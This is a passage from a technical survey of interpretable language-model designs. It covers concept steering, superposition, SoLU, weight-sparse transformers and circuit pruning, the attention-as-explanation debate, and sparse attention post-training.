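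Mid-training therefore included four short phases of steering practice on about 400 million tokens, with labels for individual tokens instead of whole chunks. While the software added a concept's vector, one loss trained the concept layer to activate that concept, and another trained the model to choose words characteristic of it. In a controlled comparison over 10 billion tokens, mid-training raised the combined score from 1.02 to 1.09 without this practice and to 1.19 with it. The practice barely affected general ability.

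Even after mid-training, steering did no better overall than prompting the earlier model with a description of the concept. Madsen and colleagues don't report the prompting score after mid-training, which may well have risen too. Steering could still be useful where a prompt is unreliable, such as when a user tries to get around an instruction. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates this use by tracing a harmful output to its concepts and suppressing them. One of its examples is a prompt that led the model to give instructions for explosive devices.

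Nearly all the evidence on Steerling-8B comes from its developer. One outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), tried to control the model by replacing its predicted concept activations with chosen values, and ran other experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, a conventional model. According to the study's title, mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". The result is a reason not to assume that a concept that can be read from a model can also be used to control it. It may not apply to the method Steerling-8B was trained with, which adds vectors to the hidden states instead of overwriting activations. The study also describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8% of them are, so many of the available concepts may have had little to do with the errors it tried to correct.

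## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

The transformer layers below Steerling-8B's concept layer are as hard to interpret as those of any other language model. Some researchers have tried to make transformer layers easier to interpret without choosing concepts in advance, by limiting how many connections each internal part can have or how many parts can be active at once.

Each transformer layer has an attention step followed by a small feedforward network, or MLP, which processes each position separately. The MLP's units, called neurons, read numbers from the hidden state and add their results back to it. Each number in the hidden state is called a channel.

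### Superposition

Neurons in ordinary language models often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated one possible cause in networks small enough to understand fully. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were usually active, but it stored all five, as directions arranged in a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

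Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The features' directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. For example, when five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, a dot product with each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero removes every false reading but also shrinks the true one to 0.69.

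The same correction fails if features 1 and 3 are active together. Feature 2, which is inactive but lies between them, has a reading of 0.62, while features 1 and 3 have readings of only 0.19 each. The correction therefore removes both active features and leaves only feature 2. Superposition works well only when few features are active at once. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, the width needed for a single linear map to recover every combination grows almost with the square of the number of active features.

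Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that ordinary networks behave like noisy, compressed versions of much larger networks with few connections, though they were unsure how far their small examples generalise. If they are right, limiting connections should discourage superposition, because superposition requires more of them. A neuron may need 100 weights to read a concept spread across 100 channels, but only one if the concept has its own channel. Designers can also widen the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, which provides more channels and reduces the need for concepts to share them.

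### SoLU and the features that normalisation restored

An earlier attempt from the same group at Anthropic left the weights alone and changed the activation function, which turns each neuron's input into its output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x contains the inputs to all the neurons in an MLP, and the multiplication is separate for each neuron. The softmax divides a total of 1 among the neurons, so strong inputs suppress weak ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). SoLU also shrinks any signal that many neurons share. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is about a quarter as long. A feature therefore keeps its strength best if it has a neuron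 to itself.

On its own, SoLU reduced performance about as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered this performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. With this addition, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

Members of the team then examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They had one or two minutes per neuron to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of the SoLU neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones. With 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few neurons.

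The added normalisation can undo SoLU's shrinking of features spread over many neurons. It divides by the standard deviation, so a vector and a copy one-tenth the size come out identical. If a spread-out feature is the only thing active, SoLU shrinks it and the normalisation restores it. One team member sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before it. He knew which activations were measured before normalisation and which after, so his judgement may have been biased, but the difference was large.

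Performance recovered once features could share neurons again, which is indirect evidence that superposition helps a model. This sharing also means that the raters saw only the tidier part of what each neuron contributed. The group later added a warning to the paper that a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to whether it has a single meaning, especially when the model's design favours clean strong activations.

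### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models whose weights are mostly zero. (This team, at OpenAI, is not the Gao and colleagues who proposed the causal test for intrinsic explanations.) They trained small transformers similar to GPT-2, most with eight layers, on Python code written by larger models.

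At each training step, the optimiser updates all the weights. The training program then keeps the entries of each matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 and the limit is two entries, it becomes 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. The optimiser still updates the zeros, so a removed weight returns if its update makes it larger in absolute value than one of the weights that were kept.

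Training starts with no zero weights, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models end with about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero. The team found that sparser models need a higher learning rate, so they scaled it by 1/√L₀, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights. They also tried penalising nonzero weights in the loss, but this gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

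At each internal step, the model passes on only the quarter of its activations with the largest magnitudes. The program also leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, so fewer neurons stop responding to anything. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in the resulting models has at most a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network.

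### Finding the circuit for a task

A sparse model still has too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part responsible for one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it must remember whether a variable is a set, which `.add` can follow, or a string, which `+=` can follow.

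They define a circuit as a set of nodes and the edges that connect them. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the hidden state. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a small circuit, they freeze the model's weights and train an on–off switch for each node:

x_i → x_i · H(τ_i)

Here x_i is the node's activation, τ_i is a trainable number, and H is 1 when τ_i is positive and 0 when it is negative. The loss is the task error plus a penalty for each node left on. H is flat everywhere except at its jump, so it provides no gradient for training, and the team uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. They then adjust the number of nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

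When a node is off, it outputs its average value over the training text instead of zero, a method called mean ablation. If a neuron nearly always outputs about 5, later layers may depend on that constant, and setting it to zero could break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. The average is still an imperfect substitute, because a model never receives an input on which thousands of nodes take their average values at once. Guide Labs tried to avoid this validity problem by training on masks.

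Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted Python code about equally well. The circuits were sufficient for the task, since the loss stayed low when every other node was turned off, and necessary, since turning off only their few nodes severely harmed performance.

The team measures circuit size mainly by counting edges, which favours sparse models. In a circuit with ten neurons and ten channels, a dense model can have an edge between every neuron and every channel, while a sparse model has far fewer because most of those weights are zero. Some of the 16-fold reduction may therefore come directly from the zero weights rather than from a simpler way of doing the task.

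### Two circuits step by step

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these are favourable examples.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the end of the string is effectively constant, so the head always attends to the opening quotation mark. It copies the mark's type to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

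The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. The team is therefore optimistic that someone could trace such a circuit without knowing the task beforehand. Some of this circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training text, so their labels are accurate for this task but don't fully describe what the nodes respond to.

A different model has to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. Its circuit works in three steps:

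1. The embedding of an opening bracket (the vector with which the model represents that token) activates a few channels that act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, which gives the average of the detector signal. It writes this average to a channel that represents depth.
3. A second head compares the depth signal with a threshold. If the signal is high enough, the head makes two closing brackets more likely.

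The team predicted two mistakes because the model averages the detector's output instead of counting brackets. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should close only one bracket. The full sparse model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The team also caused the opposite mistake in the sparse model by adding an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list.

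These predictions are stronger evidence than the size of the circuit, because they concern inputs that weren't used to find it and the long-list failure occurred in the complete model. However, the researchers produced the three-step account partly by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and increasing two remaining signals to compensate, which they acknowledge can hide superposition. They checked this simplification for one removed part by replacing its output with a rescaled copy of an earlier signal. This raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero. The circuit's six main channels also have 283 edges to the rest of the model, so the circuit would be hard to find without already knowing the task.

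The third circuit tracks a variable's type. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set or string. When the name appears again, a second head uses the copied name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues say this account is only partial.

### What sparsity costs

The team plotted each model's capability, measured by how well it predicts code, against its interpretability, measured by the average size of its circuits. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. The team calls the best available trade-offs the capability–interpretability frontier.

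Larger models improve the tradeoff between prediction quality and circuit size. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improves its predictions and shrinks its circuits. The wider model has more possible positions for its nonzero weights, and each neuron has fewer of them. More training text helps less, because it improves predictions but generally makes circuits larger.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros don't fit this pattern. The H100 processor can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on full blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware could not close the gap entirely, because it would have to route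 each weight individually. They conclude that models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

They also could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small sparse models, some nodes used in harder tasks have several meanings, and some carry information in how strongly they activate, not just whether they do. The bracket model's depth channel, for example, has different levels for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Circuits for complex behaviour in larger models could be too big for people to read without automated help.

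### Bridges to a dense model

Because sparse models need so much compute, the team also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model with the same number of layers and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention step and each MLP. One part of each bridge translates the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and another translates it back.

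Training adds three losses to the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss. The first penalises differences between each translated hidden state and the real one. For the second, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, the bridge translates its hidden state, and the sparse model finishes the computation. The third starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. The second and third losses compare the final probabilities with those of the original dense model, so the other model must also be able to continue from the translated state.

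In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's channel for quotation type to the value it would have for a single mark, translated the change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they edited a channel that is strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon, such as those beginning with "while". This also changed the dense model's prediction in the intended direction, but by less.

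Both experiments used four-layer models and hand-picked nodes. They show that the translated direction influences the dense model's output, but the dense model could still compute the type of quotation mark differently from the sparse one. The explanation is native to the sparse model but post hoc for the dense one, so its faithfulness to the dense model needs to be tested separately. Gao and colleagues suggest bridging a large model only on a narrow range of important text, such as cases of deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything the model does.

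### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories. He used three tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits on two of the tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The advantage of sparse models therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, although it varies between tasks.

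Drori then tested whether pruning (the procedure that switches nodes off) can find a circuit that the model doesn't use. He invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the full model had no reason to have learned this rule. With thousands of nodes to choose from, pruning can apparently combine leftover effects into a new behaviour. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the method does distinguish the two tasks somewhat.

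Even circuits for real tasks sometimes worked differently from the full model. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head that focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only values that were large on names and almost zero on other words. In another case, a node responded differently to questions and statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

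The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. All the examples used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could match the pronoun to the gender of the first name or to the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works on new sentences with two people of the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on these sentences. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new sentences.

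Normalisation again provides a loophole, because removing most nodes shrinks the hidden state and the final normalisation scales it up, so a few nodes can have much more influence than they had in the full model. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scaling made them generalise better in one model but worse in another, so it did not solve the problem.

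Unlike OpenAI, he set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits. He later suspected that mean ablation might have produced more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. He also limits his conclusion to the pruning method and doesn't claim that sparse training itself fails. Still, the nonsense task shows that sufficiency is weak evidence when an optimiser has chosen the nodes. Necessity is also inconclusive, because a node can matter to the full model while playing a different role in the circuit. The bracket circuit is more convincing than most because it correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model.

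Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass, a circuit must perform just as well when researchers replace an irrelevant node's value with one from any other text, and when they swap two values that supposedly mean the same thing. A commenter on Drori's post proposes a related remedy, removing random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes so that pruning can't rely on one convenient combination of removals.

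### Limiting active neurons and decomposing finished models

Another option is to leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons can be active. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 with the largest activations can contribute at each position, and the rest output exactly zero. Normalisation cannot restore these zeros, whereas it could restore the weak activations in SoLU, which were only made smaller.

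In a test of the neurons, GPT-4o-mini described each one from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Its predictions were correct 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with equally wide MLPs scored 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from the limit rather than the extra width.

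Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP to imitate one of the sparse ones. Each neuron in the dense MLP mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. This directly demonstrates that compression can create superposition in a model of natural language, whereas the five-feature network used artificial data.

How much wider a sparse model must be than a dense one depends on the comparison. From 28 sparse models and 7 dense ones, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times wider to keep the loss the same. But the MLPs in their main sparse model were eight times as wide as those in the dense model that matched it. They also found circuits for individual predictions, with a median of 12 neurons. These circuits may have the weakness that Drori identified, because the method chose neurons for their effect on one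 prediction and set all other neurons to zero.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model altogether. They approximate a finished model's weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, that contain mostly zeros. Each column of A, paired with a row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. The fitting procedure chooses A and B to minimise the average of

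‖hW − hAB‖²

over vectors h that the model actually produces, while limiting the number of nonzero entries. Errors on inputs that the model rarely meets therefore matter little.

This method matched the trained alternatives at replacing a matrix while using less than 1% as much data, and its circuits usually had fewer connections. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2, but the errors accumulated, so they had to fine-tune the nonzero entries afterwards. They also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any model trained with sparse weights, but replaced only one matrix at a time. The method is applied after training, so its units describe an approximation of the original weights.

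Sparse training might still produce better units, because the model has to compute with few connections from the start. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models each have an interpretable role. Other researchers have applied sparsity to attention.

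## Training attention in language models to be readable

Attention weights look more like an explanation than most other parts of a language model do, because each row sums to one and so seems to show how much each word counted. After transformers appeared, researchers published many visualisations of attention, which, according to Barez and colleagues, provoked a dispute over whether the weights explain a model's behaviour. This matters for training because a readable attention pattern is of little use if it misrepresents what the prediction depends on.

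### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied models that read a text with a recurrent network, which processes the words in order and produces a hidden state for each one. Attention gives every hidden state a weight, and an output layer makes the prediction from the weighted sum. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

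They ranked the words in each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much removing the word changed the output. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with removal. On posts about baseball, τ with gradients was only 0.07.

Jain and Wallace then replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately. Agreement between attention and gradients rose to 0.67 on the film reviews and 0.79 on the baseball posts. In this simpler model, each weight applies only to its own word's information, so attention probably misleads in large part because recurrent networks mix information between positions. They acknowledged that gradients and word removal are also imperfect measures of importance, though these two agreed with each other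 better than either did with attention.

The second test kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. One version shuffled the weights at random. Another searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model's original attention focused on "waste" and an alternative pattern focused on "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 with both. Such alternatives were often easy to find.

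For example, suppose the recurrent network has carried the effect of "waste" into the next two hidden states, so that each of these states, like the one at "waste" itself, would contribute −4 to the score if it had all the attention weight. Any division of the weight among the three then gives −4, even one that puts no weight on "waste".

### What the reply established

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, bypassing the trained component that normally computes them. This did not show that any single model would produce all the alternative patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may offer one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make it false.

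They ran four tests on the classification tasks. The first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two sets of news texts, this barely lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other). They dropped these tasks from the debate, since learned attention can't explain much if a model performs about as well without it. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did matter there.

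The second test retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. Attention varied little on short film-review sentences but considerably on the records of patients without diabetes, so finding a very different pattern for those records is less surprising.

In the third test, they gave the recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, the simpler model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent model's weights. The recurrent model's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. This doesn't establish that the weights are faithful, because they may still misdescribe how the recurrent model reached its prediction.

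The fourth test trained a complete adversarial model with the loss

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ_a and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original model, and α_a and α_b are their attention weights. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. The loss rewards the adversary for matching the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, the adversary's attention differed from the original by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69, while its predictions changed by only 0.014 and its F1 score was still 0.906. The adversarial attention patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and on three of the four tasks the simple model performed much worse when guided by adversarial weights than by the original ones. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter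 concluded from these results that researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

The adversary, itself an example of training on attention, shows that the ordinary task loss leaves attention partly undetermined. A designer can therefore add a term that makes attention more readable while barely reducing accuracy. For the same reason, an added term can produce a pattern that looks convincing but has little to do with the prediction. Task loss can be low in both cases, so anyone who trains attention needs a separate test of faithfulness.

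One test of an explanation removes words in the order of importance it gives them and counts how many removals it takes to change the model's decision. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that combining each attention weight with its gradient predicted important words better than the weight alone.

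### Supervised attention in machine translation

Translation researchers had trained attention directly a few years before this dispute. A translation model writes one word at a time and, for each, attends to the words of the source sentence. Older statistical systems already had software for aligning translated sentence pairs, meaning that it worked out which words correspond. Researchers used these alignments as labels and added a term to the translation loss:

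L = L_translation − λ Σ_i Σ_j A_ij log α_ij

A_ij is 1 if output word i corresponds to source word j and 0 otherwise, and α_ij is the attention weight between them. If an output word has several counterparts, the 1 is split among them. For example, when a model translates "la maison bleue" as "the blue house", the label for "blue" points to "bleue". An attention weight of 0.3 on "bleue" adds 1.20 to the loss, while a weight of 0.9 adds 0.11.

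Researchers reported in 2016 that training attention on alignment labels improved both alignments and translations in Chinese-to-English experiments. The labels gave the model information about word order that it would otherwise have had to learn from the translations alone. Jain and Wallace had the impression that translation research seldom emphasised interpretability. The alignment loss doesn't guarantee interpretability, because the labels describe how two sentences correspond, not how the model chose a word. The hidden states also mix information from several words, so even a perfect alignment may not show everything the model used.

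Chrysostomou and Aletras later applied the idea to text classifiers. To make explanations more faithful, they proposed SaLoss, an added loss that guides attention in BERT, a widely used model for analysing text. They derived its targets from information about important words, which they extracted from the training data beforehand.

### IvRA's losses for simulatability, faithfulness and consistency

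Another approach builds the tests of an explanation into the loss. *IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) first combines a transformer's many attention patterns into one importance score per word, using trainable coefficients to weight each feature, attention head and layer. It then trains the model with one or more of four losses alongside the ordinary classification loss.

The simulatability loss uses a second model, the student, which learns to reproduce the main model's predictions with help from the main model's importance scores. After each update to the student, training adjusts the main model's attention parameters in the direction that would have made the student more accurate. The student is tested without the scores, so they can't improve its accuracy just by encoding the answers.

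Two losses concern faithfulness. An explanation is comprehensive if removing the highest-scoring words lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, and sufficient if those words alone are enough to maintain it. Let x be the full text, t the highest-scoring words, x∖t the text without them, and CE the cross-entropy. The losses can then be written as

L_comp = max(0, μ_c + CE(x) − CE(x∖t))

L_suff = max(0, μ_s + CE(t) − CE(x))

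The margins μ_c and μ_s, set to 1 and 0.1 in the reported results, limit how far training pushes these differences. If the cross-entropy is 0.1 with the full text and 0.6 without the highest-scoring words, L_comp is 0.5. L_comp reaches zero once removing those words raises the cross-entropy by 1.

For each pair of texts, the consistency loss divides the KL divergence between their importance scores by the distance between their hidden states (plus a small constant). The penalty is therefore large when the model represents two texts similarly but their explanations differ.

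The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and answering questions about a passage (SQuAD). Xie and colleagues used ELECTRA, a text-analysis model, for their main results, and the table gives its SNLI scores. LIME is a post hoc method that fits a simple model to predictions on altered inputs. Attention-SMaT is an earlier method that learns weights for attention heads. The IvRA scores come from separate models, each trained on the criterion in its row. These models use sparsemax, a substitute for softmax that can give a word a weight of exactly zero.

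| Criterion | Average attention | LIME | Attention-SMaT | IvRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (higher is better) | 0.906 | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.939 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.350 | 0.360 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.514 | 0.401 | 0.330 | 0.220 |
| Consistency (higher is better) | 0.211 | 0.273 | 0.333 | 0.357 |

Only IvRA's lead over Attention-SMaT in sufficiency is larger than the reported errors. Using softmax instead of sparsemax raised comprehensiveness to 0.427, probably because softmax spreads importance over more words. No single model achieved all the scores in the IvRA column. Models that Xie and colleagues trained on combined criteria always scored worse on each criterion than a model trained for that criterion alone.

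Baseline accuracy on SNLI was 91.2%. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with sufficiency training, 1.4 with simulatability, 3.7 with comprehensiveness and 6.5 with consistency. Consistency training also lowered the SQuAD score by 10.4 points. The consistency loss may be the wrong objective in some cases, since two nearly identical reviews can differ in the one word that reverses their meaning.

The faithfulness scores are hard to interpret because IvRA trains on almost the same quantities that the tests measure. A model can satisfy the comprehensiveness loss by highlighting the words it already relies on, or by becoming more sensitive to the removal of whichever words it highlights. In the second case, the explanation can still be accurate for the new model. Training on shortened texts also makes such inputs familiar, which helps with the validity condition. But the scores don't show that the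 explanation would pass a kind of test that wasn't used in training. The combined importance scores also appear to summarise attention without being used to compute the prediction.

IvRA's explanations scored 0.78 for agreement with the words people had marked in film reviews after simulatability training, but 0.62 after comprehensiveness training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary averaged attention scored 0.68, so training for comprehensiveness, a form of faithfulness, made the explanations less plausible, meaning less like human ones.

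All of these results are for classification. Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, which can generate text, but on the same three tasks. A text generator makes a new prediction at every token, so these losses would need a new set of importance scores and several altered inputs each time. The experiments don't show whether that much computation would be practical or whether the quality of the writing would be preserved.

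### Removing attention edges after training

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) take a finished language model that predicts the next token and train it further until it uses very few attention edges. An attention edge is a connection through which one position can receive information from another.

Softmax can't remove an edge, because every weight it outputs is above zero. The method therefore adds an on–off gate to each edge:

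A_ij ~ Bernoulli(σ(q_i · k_j))

Output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)] V

In the first line, the gate A_ij is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and 0 otherwise, where σ is the sigmoid function. The gate opens 98% of the time when the dot product is 4 and 2% of the time when it is −4. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a closed gate makes the attention weight exactly zero. The gradient is computed from a smooth approximation, as with the switches in OpenAI's circuit search.

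The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of their probabilities. This is an L0 penalty: it counts edges regardless of their size, so shrinking a weight from 0.1 to 0.001 earns nothing. Training solves

minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ

where |A_l| is the number of open gates in layer l, CE is the next-token loss and τ is the highest loss allowed. An adjustable weight λ on the term (CE − τ) enforces the limit. When the loss is too high, λ rises and training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below the limit, λ falls and training removes more edges. The designer chooses an acceptable loss instead of guessing how strong the penalty should be.

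| Model | Parameters | Length of training texts | Original loss | Target loss | Edges left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses. Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss, but the targets are slightly higher than the original, by an amount equivalent to about 2% more perplexity for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. A 64-token text has 2,080 pairs of a position with itself or an earlier one, so 0.22% is about five edges per head.

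Draye and colleagues report that OLMo stayed close to its original performance on several benchmarks. In a preliminary experiment on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model kept about 0.4% of its edges. It scored 0.919 and 0.922 on two tests of finding a piece of information in a long text, while a conventional version scored 0.918 and 0.925. Retrieving a single item may need few edges, so these tests are weaker evidence of how the model performs on tasks that combine information from many places.

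### How much simpler the circuits become

To find a circuit, Draye and colleagues compared a prompt that leads to the right answer with an altered one that leads to a wrong answer. They swapped in the altered prompt's activations for one component at a time and ranked the components by how much each swap changed the logits. They then kept the highest-ranked components, froze the rest and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

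On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads, compared with 61 for the original. Across the other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The figures for heads are more informative, because training had already removed more than 99% of the edges. A large drop in a circuit's edges is therefore partly automatic, as it was for models with mostly zero weights.

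They also traced how named features influence each other through attention, using a sparse approximation of GPT-2's MLPs. For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', features for "large" influenced the answer "small" mostly through five heads in the sparse model and through more than forty in the original. All five carried information directly from the word "large" to the last position. The software could skip closed gates because they contribute exactly nothing, which cut the calculation from hours to minutes.

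The sparse model's circuits differ from those in the original GPT-2. The two models shared 40–50% of their most important heads but only 5–10% of their edges, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues consider this difference intended, because they want the model to reorganise its computation. As with OpenAI's bridges, an explanation of the sparse model would need separate testing before anyone applied it to the original.

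### SPARTAN and indirect paths

The method comes from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a world model that predicts how the objects in a scene will move. Its open gates are meant to show which objects influence each other at a given moment. For example, two billiard balls should have an edge between them when they are about to collide, but not when they are far apart. SPARTAN uses the same gates and a similar constraint, with the limit τ set to the loss of a model that keeps all its edges. Lei and colleagues report that SPARTAN identifies causal connections more accurately than earlier models.

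The main difference is in what the penalty counts. If object 3 influences object 2 in the first layer, and object 2 influences object 1 in the second, information can travel from 3 to 1 although neither layer has that edge. SPARTAN therefore multiplies the gates of all its layers into a path matrix:

Ā = (A^L + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

The identity matrix I represents information that stays where it is. Each entry of Ā counts the paths from one object to another. Draye and colleagues add up the edges in each layer instead, so their penalty doesn't directly discourage long indirect paths.

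Even when a language model's attention maps are almost empty, every word in the text may have influenced the answer. For example, a model with six layers and one head per layer could process a text of 64 tokens as follows. In the first layer, every second position attends to the one before it, which takes 32 attention edges. In the second, every fourth position attends to the position two places back, which takes 16. The distance keeps doubling and the number of edges keeps halving until, after the sixth layer, the last position can hold information from every token. This takes 63 edges in total, or about 0.5% of those available.

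### From few edges to a faithful explanation

A closed gate guarantees that the head passes nothing between those two positions in that layer. This guarantee is also valid in the Guide Labs sense, because the model learned to work with closed gates. An open gate shows only that information can pass, not what the information is, how much it matters or where it first came from.

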